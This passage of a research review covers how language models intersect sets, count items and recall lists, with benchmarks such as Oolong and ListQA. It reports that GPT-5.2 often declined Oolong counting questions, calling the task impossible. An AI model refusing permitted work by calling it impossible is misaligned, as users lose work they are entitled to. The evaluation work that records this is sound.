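If long lists cause errors, a natural remedy is to give the model shorter ones. *Graph of Thoughts*, a system for dividing a problem among several prompts, does this for intersections. *Graph of Thoughts* (2023) describes how it splits the second set, B, into parts, has the model intersect each part with the first set, A, and merges the results. With two parts, this works because:

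A ∩ (B₁ ∪ B₂) = (A ∩ B₁) ∪ (A ∩ B₂)

In the film club, A is the set of science-fiction films: *2001*, *Alien*, *Moon* and *The Matrix*. We can split the films shot in England into two parts, one with *2001* and *Alien* and the other with *Moon* and *Labyrinth*. The first part shares *2001* and *Alien* with A, and the second shares *Moon*. Combining these results gives the correct three films.

*Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) describes a version that halves the first set instead, which works equally well for intersections. For a difference, it matters which set we split. To find the science-fiction films not shot in England, we have to split the science-fiction list. If we split the English list and merged the results in the same way, any film removed using one part would still be in the results from the other, so we would get the whole science-fiction list back.

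Work on these systems scores an answer by counting its errors. If C is the model's answer, then:

error = |C ∖ (A ∩ B)| + |(A ∩ B) ∖ C| + duplicates

The first term counts extra items and the second counts missing ones. The earlier answer of *2001*, *Alien*, *The Matrix* and *Labyrinth* has two extra films and lacks *Moon*, so its error is 3. Unlike F1, this score does not adjust for the size of the set, so an error of 3 is very bad for a set of three films but quite good for a set of ninety.

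The 2023 tests used GPT-3.5 and sets of 32, 64 and 128 elements, with 25 to 75 percent of the elements in both sets. Splitting and merging gave fewer errors than a single prompt, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and its advantage grew with set size.

*ARIES* (Gimenes, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to two newer models. It counted missing and extra elements but not duplicates. The table gives the range of average errors that remained after splitting, for three versions of the procedure with different settings.

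| Elements per set | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.1 |
| 64 | 1.3 to 3.4 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 128 | 12.7 to 13.2 | 0.0 to 2.5 |

Length still matters after splitting, and on the longest sets the 70B model had about 13 missing or extra elements. The plan also has to be good. When Gimenes and colleagues let a language model choose each step, the average error on these sets rose to 23.0 for the 70B model and 4.6 for the 405B model.

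In their measurements with sets of 32, the model solved a part correctly 75 percent of the time, and an attempt to repair a wrong part succeeded 71 percent of the time. Merging always worked. If there are four parts and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right at the first attempt is 0.75⁴, or 32 percent. Allowing one repair for each wrong part raises it to about 74 percent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra attempts, and not from the shorter lists alone.

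These systems generate several answers, score them and keep the best, but calculating the score above requires the true intersection, which is the answer to the problem. The results show that a model can do better on smaller pieces, but someone without the right answer could not select the best attempt in this way.

### A limit on the flow of information

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why some questions about a list are harder than others. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its computation at each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. So it has no information about the second list while it processes the first. When it answers, it has to combine information from both lists using attention, a mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Schnabel and colleagues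 conjecture that attention can pass only a small amount of information accurately.

They turn this idea into a simplified mathematical model, the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It works as follows:

1. Cut the input at any point into an earlier and a later part.
2. Summarise the earlier part in at most *a* bits, without looking at the later part.
3. Now look at the later part, and use it to pick out at most *b* tokens from the earlier part. Judge each earlier token separately, without comparing it with the others.
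4. Work out the answer from the summary, the chosen tokens and the later part.

The method has to give the right answer wherever the cut falls. If more than *b* tokens qualify in step 3, it has to work with any *b* of them. A problem is "easy" if *a* and *b* can stay fixed as the input grows, and "hard" if they have to grow too.

Suppose the input consists of these two lists, and the cut comes right after *Moon* in the second:

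Science fiction: *2001*, *Alien*, *Moon*, *The Matrix*

Shot in England: *Moon*, | *Alien*, *2001*, *Labyrinth*

To tell whether the lists have any film in common, a model needs to find only one shared title. A single bit in the summary can record that *Moon* has already appeared in both. If there had been no match before the cut, step 3 could look back for a title that also appears after it, and find *Alien*. One bit and one token are enough, even for very long lists. Schnabel and colleagues prove this for sets written as rows of 0s and 1s, but the same reasoning works for titles. Checking whether a particular item is on a list is similarly easy, because a single match is enough.

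If the query instead asks for a science-fiction film that was *not* shot in England, *2001*, *Alien* and *The Matrix* are all still possible answers at the cut. The summary has to record all three, because the rest of the second list could rule out any of them. Step 3 can't solve the problem either. If it looks back for science-fiction titles that are missing from the later part, it finds both *The Matrix* and *Moon*, because it checks each title separately and doesn't take into account that *Moon* was on the second list before the cut. If only one token can get through, it may come from *Moon* instead of *The Matrix*.

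Longer lists can contain many such decoys. The proof uses them to fill the available attention, so the answer depends entirely on the summary. If the summary is too short, two different sets of remaining candidates must share the same summary, even though some ending of the second list requires a different answer for each set. For a fixed *b*, the summary must therefore grow in proportion to the number of different items that could appear.

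Schnabel and colleagues tested the theory on versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, using 100 examples for each input length, up to about 200 elements.

| Task | Theory | Result without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Are two rows of 0s and 1s identical? | Easy | Mostly good at every length |
| Do two sets have no member in common? | Easy | Poor |
| Name an item in the first set but not the second | Hard | Accuracy fell, but only mildly |
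| Are most of the items 1s? | Hard | No better than guessing at length 200 |

The theory did well on several other tasks, such as finding a path through a network, but it fit the two set tasks in the middle of the table badly. Schnabel and colleagues suggest an explanation for each. When sets are written as 0s and 1s, a model has to match positions in two long rows, and the theory assumes it can do this perfectly. The difficulty of a set difference depends on how many different items could appear, and making the lists longer increases that number only indirectly.

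These explanations are plausible, but they leave the theory with limited support on set questions in particular. The theory covers only one-token answers, so it does not classify the task of listing an intersection. It also cannot explain why "East" seemed to be a card suit in one order and not in another, since it classes membership as an easy problem. "Easy" means only that limited information flow is not an obstacle, so a model can still fail for other reasons.

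### What step-by-step reasoning changes

The limit applies to each token the model produces, so a model can get around it by writing more tokens. For the set difference, it could go through the science-fiction films one at a time and note whether each is on the English list. Each check is an easy membership question, and the notes become part of the input for the next step, so the model no longer has to fit all the candidates into one summary. Schnabel and colleagues prove that, with enough written steps, 2 bits and 3 tokens are enough for any problem a computer can solve, although the number of steps may be impractically large.

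In these experiments, letting the ordinary models reason for about 250 words improved their results modestly on hard tasks with short inputs, and hardly at all on set difference. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such limit, did extremely well on the main hard tasks. They often used thousands of tokens for one answer, and sometimes more than 10,000.

A newer result supports this. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 their test with lists of 15 words. Without reasoning, its F1 was 0.259 higher when it judged the words than when it listed the matches. With reasoning, the difference was 0.008, too small to distinguish from zero. So models show the large gap between judging and listing only when they answer without reasoning, at least when the list is short and the condition is a simple rule.

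Developers can also train models on such exercises. *Reasoning Core* (2025) describes a program that generates unlimited practice problems, including set intersections and tests of whether two lists contain the same elements. These problems use numbers, dates and words in several languages, and they get longer as the difficulty rises.

Models may still be less accurate on longer lists. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that reasoning models, including o1 and DeepSeek R1, also became less accurate when simple tasks required more steps. They did not test set operations, but the cause they propose, a small chance of error at every step, would affect a model that checks a thousand titles one by one. A perfect score on 15 words would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would handle a list that long.

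## Why do models miscount?

A model asked a "how many" question may face any of three different tasks. If the prompt contains a list of films, the model only has to count the titles. If the films are scattered through a long text or thousands of documents, it has to find them before it can count them. And if the training text contained a sentence such as "she wrote 14 novels", the model can repeat the number even if it can't name any of the books. Each task has its own typical errors, and a fix for one may not help with another.

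### Counting a short list

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest case. Each prompt listed 3 to 15 items in brackets and asked how many there were, with a single number as the answer. The items were common English words, rare English words, words in another language, words in mixed scripts, or random strings of letters and digits. There were 20 lists for each kind and length, for a total of 1,300 prompts. The seven models tested were open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025.

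| Model | Correct, common words | Correct, random strings | Typical wrong answer (common words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 93% | Too high |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | An even number near the true odd one |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 77% | An even number near the true odd one |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | An even number near the true odd one |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 54% | Too low |
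| Gemma-2-27B | 38% | 46% | An even number near the true odd one |
| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few middling numbers, such as 8 or 11 |

Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5 percent of the lists of eleven, which it tended to count as twelve. Across all five kinds of list, it was 40 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 and 15.

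All seven models counted the random strings better than the common words, even though the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against the common view among researchers that miscounting comes from the input, because tokens may split words in confusing ways or attention may become less precise as the list grows. Either problem should affect all models in much the same way and make lists with more tokens harder to count. But random strings are also easier to tell apart than ordinary words, so the result doesn't rule out every explanation of this kind.

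Ait Hou and colleagues then used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the length of the list from a model's internal values. When the model answered wrongly, the probe still predicted the right length 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for probes fitted to shuffled lengths. So the network usually held information about the correct count, and the error probably arose late, when the model turned that information into a number. However, a probe doesn't prove that the model can use that information. A probe fitted only to lists of up to ten items also failed to generalize, predicting a length of about ten for every longer list.

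If the error arises late in the network, changing a late component might fix it. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one such component. This corrected 20 percent of the failures on odd lengths in Qwen2.5-32B and 25 percent in the 14B version, but only 5.5 percent in Gemma, which makes the same kind of mistake. Even in Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

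Prompting the models to write out the items before giving the number was much simpler and worked far better. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma then got 98 to 100 percent right on lists of 10 to 15 items, and OLMo did nearly as well. So these models can count a short list, but they do it badly when they have to answer immediately.

Writing out the steps helps less as the text grows. Malek and colleagues asked models to count how often each of several words occurred in a paragraph. The reasoning model o1 was almost perfect on short paragraphs, but its accuracy fell below 40 percent when the text was more than ten times as long and it had to count at least three different words.

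### Counting across a long text

*Oolong*, a benchmark by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), tests counting on a much larger scale. Its synthetic half joins short texts of one kind, such as text messages, news items or reviews, into inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. An input of 128,000 tokens can hold roughly 1,350 news items. Each text has a date and a user ID. The model might have to count the spam messages or determine whether a topic became more common after a certain date, and it has to classify the texts itself. There are 400 test questions at each input length.

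Labels and dates have to match exactly, but a number can earn partial credit:

score = 0.75^|predicted count − true count|

An answer that is off by one earns 0.75, and one that is off by five earns 0.24. This scoring is strict for large counts. A model that answers 410 when the true count is 400 is only 2.5 percent off but earns 0.06.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
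| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this half of Oolong. The model scored 64 percent at 128,000 tokens when it read the input directly. The test used only 50 questions, so the true figure could be 13 points higher or lower. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) still says that frontier models have not saturated this half.

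To test whether the models were mislabeling individual texts, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label for every text. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in set reasoning, meaning picking out the relevant items and adding them up.

Some low scores come from missing answers rather than wrong counts. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted 32 percent of the questions, often describing the task as impossible, and got 53 percent of those right. GPT-5 attempted 83 percent and got 45 percent of those right. GPT-5.2 was more accurate when it answered, but its overall score was much lower. Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45 percent of the questions at that length because it reached its output limit while still reasoning.

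The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons* show, in which players roll dice to decide what happens. Fans had already tallied the rolls and spells by hand, and the questions ask for totals like these. GPT-5 scored 58.7 when it read one episode of about 55,000 tokens. Its score dropped by 16 points when it instead had up to five steps to search the transcript for relevant lines.

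### Why the top few passages cannot support a count

Many systems never read the whole collection. A retriever ranks the passages by how well they match the question, and the model sees only the top few, a fixed number usually called *k*. This suits a question about one fact, because one good passage may be enough. For a count, every member matters. If each passage mentions one member and the reference set is G, then:

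completeness ≤ k / |G|

Suppose 50 people in a collection of résumés have managed a project, and the system retrieves 20 résumés. It can find at most 40 percent of those people, even if its ranking is perfect.

Retrieving more passages doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows the size of G in advance and the ranking doesn't show where the members end. A larger *k* also brings in more near misses, and each near miss the model wrongly accepts raises the count by one. Several passages may mention the same person, so the model also has to recognise duplicates.

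A relevant passage may also rank low because its wording differs from the question's. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How many papers apply to the legal domain?", for which an ordinary retriever missed one of the relevant passages for this reason. A system that searched in several steps did no better, because it stopped once it had found some of the evidence. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) has a category of questions whose facts are spread over 4 to 10 company documents, so missing one of them makes the count wrong.

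GlobalQA, from *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), has more than 13,000 questions about a collection of over 2,000 résumés. About a sixth of the questions ask for a count, and the rest ask for rankings or extremes. About 43 percent of the questions require more than 20 résumés to answer, and the maximum is 50. Checking this many résumés by hand was impractical, so a program computed the reference answers, and a language model searched the whole collection for résumés that the retriever had missed.

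Luo and colleagues retrieved 20 résumés at a time, and no system scored above 2.8 out of 100 on the count questions. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small and now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. Their own system has a tool that counts exactly, yet with the largest model it scored 0.01 on counts, probably because the tool received the wrong résumés. The retrieved documents matched the right ones with an F1 of only 13 out of 100.

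Systems that can filter the whole collection do better than plain retrieval. In the *ScalableRAG* (2026) tests on the smallest collection size, plain retrieval matched the reference answer exactly on 17 percent of questions. A system with exact operations over the entire collection, such as filtering and counting distinct items, matched it on 51 percent.

### Numbers that someone else has counted

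Sometimes the total is already published, and a system only has to find it. *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text* (Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum, 2022) showed that search engines of the time could still give confusing answers. For "number of songs by John Lennon", Google's top result gave "more than 150". For the full question, "how many songs did John Lennon write", it gave "almost 200". Adding "for the Beatles" brought up 84.55, 18 and 61.

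These numbers may be consistent, because they describe different sets. The 18 were songs Lennon wrote with Paul McCartney, and the 61 were songs he wrote separately. The fraction presumably comes from dividing the credit for joint work. Counting the songs in a knowledge base doesn't settle the number either. Wikidata listed 217 songs by Lennon but did not always record whether he wrote them for the Beatles. A query for those the Beatles performed returned 160, including songs he wrote jointly, while a web page said he co-wrote about 180 for the band.

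Ghosh and colleagues built a system that collects such numbers from many passages and combines them. Suppose five passages give 150, 160, 180, 180 and 210, and the system assigns them confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The answer with the highest confidence is 150, and the most frequent is 180. The system takes the weighted median, the point with half of the total confidence on either side, which is 160. This protects against a single bad passage, but if the passages count different sets, the result may be wrong for all of them.

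The system therefore also sorts the phrases that contain the numbers. For the languages of Indonesia, its answer is 700, and it treats "750 dialects" as another way of describing the same set. It classes "27 major regional languages" and "5 official languages" as subgroups, and "2000 ethnic groups" as a count of something else. Even so, on the main test set it answered 85 percent of the questions, and only 38 percent of those answers came within 10 percent of the reference number.

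Answers can also conflict because they change over time. Ghosh and colleagues found that half of the questions in their sample had answers that changed almost continuously, such as the number of people a company employs. Only 30 percent had answers that never changed.

A language model that answers from memory may well repeat a number from its training text that is out of date or that counts a narrower set than the one asked about. The reader can't detect either error from the number alone.

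### When a wrong set gives the right count

One of the questions that Ghosh and colleagues discuss is how many novels Jane Austen completed. The answer is six. Suppose a model lists these and gives six as its count:

*Sense and Sensibility*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Mansfield Park*, *Emma*, *Persuasion*, *Sanditon*

Austen never finished *Sanditon*, and the list lacks *Northanger Abbey*. Precision and completeness are both 5/6, or 0.83, and exact set match is 0, but the count is perfect. The two mistakes cancel, because for any answer A and reference set G:

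|A| − |G| = |A ∖ G| − |G ∖ A|

The left side is the error in the count. The right side is the number of false members minus the number of missing ones, which here is 1 − 1 = 0.

Correcting a list can make its count less accurate. If the model removed *Sanditon*, precision would rise to 1.00 and F1 from 0.83 to 0.91, but the count would drop from six, the correct number, to five. An evaluator who looked only at the count would prefer the original list.

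Something similar happened in a test by Zhu and colleagues, who wrote 362 "how many" questions about 45 research papers and hid the papers in a larger collection of unrelated ones. Their system kept 21 percent of the relevant passages, and its counts were off by an average of 3.2. Plain retrieval kept only 0.8 percent, but its counts were off by an average of 2.3. With so little evidence, those counts must have been close mostly by luck. More than half of the questions have an answer of five or less, so a small guess is rarely far off.

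### Reporting counts and counting by code

Evaluations should therefore report a count score alongside the precision and completeness of the list it is based on. For a document collection, it also helps to report the share of relevant passages the system found. Each question should define the set and state the date, because otherwise a model may lose marks for a number that is correct for a slightly different set. Evaluations should also report refusals separately, as the results for GPT-5.2 show.

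The extra detail also helps readers judge whether a count is right. In a user study in *Answering Count Queries with Explanatory Evidence* (2022), people judged correctly 55 percent of the time when they saw only the number, and 71 percent of the time when they also saw example members, related counts and a source passage. Even with this detail, they caught fewer than half of the wrong numbers.

Code is most useful once the members are in a form a program can read. A one-line script counts a bracketed list without error, and a COUNT command does the same for the rows a database query returns. With longer texts, a model can classify the items and a program can count the results. On Oolong, Pham and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 64 to 86 percent by letting it work on the text with files and scripts, at about a third of the cost of reading everything directly. *Recursive Agent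 Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar gain for GPT-5, from 59 to 81 percent, with a system whose agents can hand parts of the work to other agents.

The gains are less reliable when the hard part is deciding what belongs in the set. Pham and colleagues also asked models to find the five people, out of about 160, who met every condition in a query. The evidence was scattered through many documents and often worded differently from the query. For example, a "fondness for watermelon" counted as enjoying fruit. With the same files and scripts, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's sets that were exactly correct fell from 58 to 42 percent, while the share for GLM-5.3, a weaker model, rose from 0 to 66 percent.

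## How complete are lists recalled from memory?

Models count better when they list the items first, but only if they can recall them. In closed-book answering, the prompt doesn't supply the items or show which ones are missing.

### Nine thousand short lists

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) measures how much models leave out, using 9,045 questions whose answers are lists. Each answer could have 3 to 10 items, and the average is 4.7. Annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables about sports, films, politics and other subjects. Most questions are about a stated period that ended by 2024, and the rest are about facts that can't change, so the answers should not go out of date as those in WebQSP did.

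A second annotator checked every question. A later audit of 481 questions found errors in 8 (1.7 percent), far fewer than in the audit of the knowledge-base benchmarks. But the auditors compared each answer with the table it came from, so they could not detect members missing from the table.

Simple questions ask only for names, such as the films that won South Africa's Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. Multi-attribute questions also ask for details of each item, such as the year, city, capacity, type and home teams of each large stadium that opened in California between 2017 and 2024.

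The scoring works as follows:

1. A program splits the model's list and the reference list into items.
2. It measures how many words each possible pair of items shares, and then matches the items one to one so that the total overlap is as high as possible.
3. A second language model, the judge, marks each matched pair correct or incorrect. Any item without a partner is wrong.
4. The program calculates precision, completeness and F1 from the correct items.

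For the film award, one model listed *Wonderlus*, *Gaia*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Vaselinetjie*. The last three are winners, but *Wonderlus* is not, and the model missed a fourth winner, *Kanarie*. Precision, completeness and F1 are therefore all 0.75. Items are matched one to one, so a model can't earn credit twice for the same film. The judge sees one pair at a time because judges that saw the whole list tended to accept it if most of it looked right. When people graded 3,313 items by hand, the judge agreed with them on 93 percent and was slightly stricter overall.

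On a multi-attribute question, an item counts only if all its details are right. Claude Opus 4.6 named three of the five California stadiums but gave only one of the two home teams for one of them, so only two items counted and its F1 was 0.50. Scored on names alone, its F1 would have been 0.75.

### Scores from memory

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models. The table gives F1 in percent for some of them, with a dash where there is no score.

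| Model | Memory, no reasoning | Memory, with reasoning | Source page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 60.7 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 37.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 36.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 18.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | – | 37.6 |

GPT-5.4 had the best score without extended reasoning, 36.5 percent. In the sample that people graded, its lists included 37 percent of the correct members (completeness), and 35 percent of the items it listed were correct (precision). Claude Opus 4.6's errors were not spread evenly across the questions, and it scored zero on 39 percent of them.

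Every model did worse on multi-attribute questions. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5 percent on simple questions and 24.9 percent on multi-attribute ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.0 and 22.4 percent. Much of this gap may come from the rule that every detail has to be right. Under a looser measure that counts each name and detail separately, anywhere in the reply, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39 percent on simple questions and 42 percent on multi-attribute ones. Short details such as a year can match by accident, which inflates the second figure. Still, the model seems to have known many of the details without knowing all of them for a given item.

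Reasoning raised the score of every model tested both with and without it, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. Sometimes it helped the model interpret the question correctly. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked who made up a regional all-star team in college basketball, it listed four colleges without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed five players, four of whom were among the six in the reference set.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7 percent overall, with 67.7 percent on simple questions and 50.3 percent on multi-attribute ones. Its reasoning can't be switched off, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from reasoning and how much from better knowledge. However, it ran at a low reasoning setting and wrote fewer tokens than the three other models in the comparison, which suggests that the lead comes more from knowledge.

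Scores were typically only 1 to 3 points lower on lists of four or more items than on lists of three. This is what we would expect if a model recalls each member more or less independently. A longer list is then less likely to be complete, but the average share of its members that the model recalls stays the same.

The scoring gives no credit for abstaining. An empty answer and a wholly invented one both get zero, and a model can gain by guessing. If c items are correct, then:

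F1 = 2c / (|A| + |G|)

Adding an item to a list raises the expected F1 whenever the item's probability of being right is greater than half the current F1. A list with an F1 of 0.36 therefore gains, on average, from any extra item with more than an 18 percent chance of being right. A person who relied on the list would probably prefer the model to leave out an item with a chance close to 18 percent.

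The questions are also all in English, and 78 percent concern the United States. Models did worst on African and Asian subjects, but there are too few questions on those regions to affect the overall score much. The newest models in the test date from spring 2026, so current models may do better.

### With the source page in the prompt

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran repeated the test with an oracle context, the Wikipedia page that the annotator had used, to separate recall errors from set-reasoning errors. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6 to 84.7 percent. It gained 50.1 of the 65.4 points it had been missing, or about three-quarters, so most of its lost marks seem to come from recall errors.

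The true share may be somewhat lower, because some of the gain may come from the page's layout rather than the missing facts it supplies. The page usually has the members together in one table, so the model can copy the right rows. When working from memory, the model has to recall the members one by one and check each against the conditions.

Giving the models the page also changed their ranking. From memory, Gemma 4 31B scored 16.0 percent and GPT-5.4 mini scored 27.0 percent. With the page, Gemma scored 80.5 percent and GPT-5.4 mini scored 75.8 percent. The closed-book score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model reads.

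No model reached 100 percent. A few of the remaining errors come from the test itself, since 2 percent of the questions had no matching page and about 2 percent had faulty reference answers. The rest include filtering and formatting mistakes, which were much more common in small models. When given the page, Claude Opus 4.6 was 3 points worse on multi-attribute questions than on simple ones, while Ministral 3 3B was 15 points worse.

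### Stored facts and recalled facts

The oracle test can't show why a fact was missing. The fact may not be stored in the model's parameters, or it may be stored there but not produced when the model is asked this question. Both count as recall errors, but more training text would help only with the first.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested the two possibilities separately for single facts. They built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles. Each fact links a subject, which comes first in the text, to an object, which comes later. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for the object ("Where did Oasis play its first gig?"), and a reverse question asks for the subject ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

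To test whether a model has stored a fact, they showed it the article up to just before the fact's object, typically about 100 words, and had it continue the text. In a second version, a question replaced the last sentence. The model could not use extended reasoning, so it had little chance to work out the answer from other facts.

To test whether the model can recall the fact, they asked two direct and two reverse questions without the article. They collected eight responses to each question or text, and graded them like this:

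g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

stored: g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of the two tests with the article

known: g(q) > 0.5 on all four questions without it

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall about 25 to 33 percent without reasoning and 11 to 12 percent with it. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20 percent of those it had not stored. Since the facts need no chain of deductions, Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

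Unequal standards widen the gap between stored and known facts. A fact counts as stored after one success, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model that answers both direct questions but only one of the reverse ones has, by this definition, failed to recall the fact. A hundred words of context may also help a strong model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that the context does not give away, and the smallest model tested failed to complete 85 percent of them, so they can't be easy to guess.

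The figure of 95 to 98 percent cannot be assumed to hold for ListQA, because WikiProfile's facts come from the running text of articles, while ListQA's come from rows of tables, which other texts may seldom repeat. The models may never have stored many of the members missing from ListQA answers.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failed most often on rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6 percent of the stored popular facts but only 63.3 percent of the stored rare ones. Reasoning narrowed this gap from 21 percentage points to 12.5.

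GPT-5 also recalled fewer of its stored facts on reverse questions (74 percent) than on direct ones (82.9 percent), though reasoning cut the difference from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when both came with four options, and the models could often recognise the right subject even when they could not produce it.

The difficulty with reversed facts is called the reversal curse, after *The Reversal Curse* (2023), which reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The effect is much stronger in controlled training. For *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), researchers paired real names at random, for instance as husband and wife, and trained a model on the pairs in one direction. Its accuracy in the other direction stayed at zero. Accuracy rose to nearly 50 percent after they added statements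 such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which contain no information about who married whom.

Frontier models score well above zero on reversed questions, probably because many facts appear in their training text more than once and in both orders. *The Reversal Curse* suggests that this repetition hides the models' difficulty with reversal, which may remain for rarely mentioned entities. If so, reversing a question lowers accuracy more when the fact is rare, because a rare fact is more likely to appear in only one order.

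### From single facts to sets

An article about *Moon* names the film first and the place where it was shot later. "Where was *Moon* shot?" follows that order, but "Which science-fiction films were shot in England?" requires the model to go from a property to the films that have it, reversing the order for every film in the answer. A famous film such as *Alien* probably also appears on lists of English productions, which run in the same direction as the query, but an obscure film may appear only in its own article.

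This explanation goes beyond the evidence. WikiProfile contains no set queries at all, because its makers discarded any question with more than one answer.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Models recall fewer facts on reverse questions | Measured on questions with one answer |
| Models recall fewer facts from little-read pages | Measured on questions with one answer |
| Listing a set often runs against the order of the text | Inferred from how articles are written |
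| The rarest members go missing first | Inferred |
| Reasoning recovers some missing members | Inferred from higher ListQA scores, which don't show which members came back |

Work on how models generate lists makes the fourth step plausible. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found that when models listed several answers, such as the cities of a country, they first made all the answers more likely and then suppressed the ones already given. A weakly stored city would presumably get a smaller boost, so the model could give a wrong but familiar name or end the list instead.

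We can roughly estimate the size of the effect by treating Gemini 3 Pro's rates on single facts as probabilities. If a set has ten members, all stored, half popular and half rare, and the model recalls each one independently, then without reasoning its list would be 74 percent complete on average, and the chance of getting all ten would be about 4 percent. With reasoning, these figures would rise to 90 and 33 percent. Results on real sets may be worse, since listing members is usually a reversed query and the model may not have stored every member.

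### When sources disagree

The best evidence that models omit rarer items comes from questions on which sources conflict. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched web pages for such conflicts and built ElephantBench, a benchmark of 1,094 questions. For instance, some sources say Mother Teresa was born on August 26, 1910, and others say August 27. An answer is complete if it gives every account the benchmark lists and nothing false, and partial if it gives at least one account but not all. Any other answer, including any with a false item, is a failure.

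Even the best of the 32 models, Kimi K3, answered only 52.4 percent of the questions completely. It answered another 45.3 percent partially and failed on 2.4 percent, so it could have scored almost full marks on a conventional test with one accepted answer per question.

Pan and colleagues then counted how many documents in a large web collection supported each account. When more documents supported the more common account, models failed less often but gave partial answers more often. Each standard deviation of additional support for the less common account went with a 15-percentage-point increase in complete answers. Frequent mention of one item therefore helps a model give some answer, but a complete answer seems to require mentions of the second item too. These are correlations, and the collection only approximates each model's training data.

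Unlike two films in a list, two birth dates for the same person also contradict each other, so a model may leave one out because the other seems more reliable. In two cases, a model gave both accounts when it answered directly, but with reasoning it treated one as the consensus and dropped the other. It evidently had both facts, so the 52.4 percent probably understates what models store. Overall, though, reasoning helped larger models, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points.

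### Careers and dates

If reversal were the main problem, lists that follow the order of the text should be nearly complete. *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (Dumitru, V and colleagues, 2025) tests such lists with TLQA, a benchmark of 1,655 questions that start from a person and ask for every team the person played for or every political post the person held, with dates. The average answer has 8.6 items, and the reference sets come from Wikipedia infoboxes.

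When GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answered from memory, its lists had a precision of 0.62 and a completeness of 0.49, for an F1 of 0.53. With the right information box in the prompt, its F1 was 0.93. From memory, it missed about half of the items even though the questions were asked in the easier direction, so reversal can't fully explain the omissions.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, shows a similar pattern in *Beyond Questions* (2026), which had models write out facts about an entity from memory. With one of the prompts, about 71 percent of GPT-5.4's statements counted as supported, but they covered only about 22 percent of the reference facts. Part of that shortfall may be facts the model could recall but left out, since no prompt makes clear which facts are worth stating.

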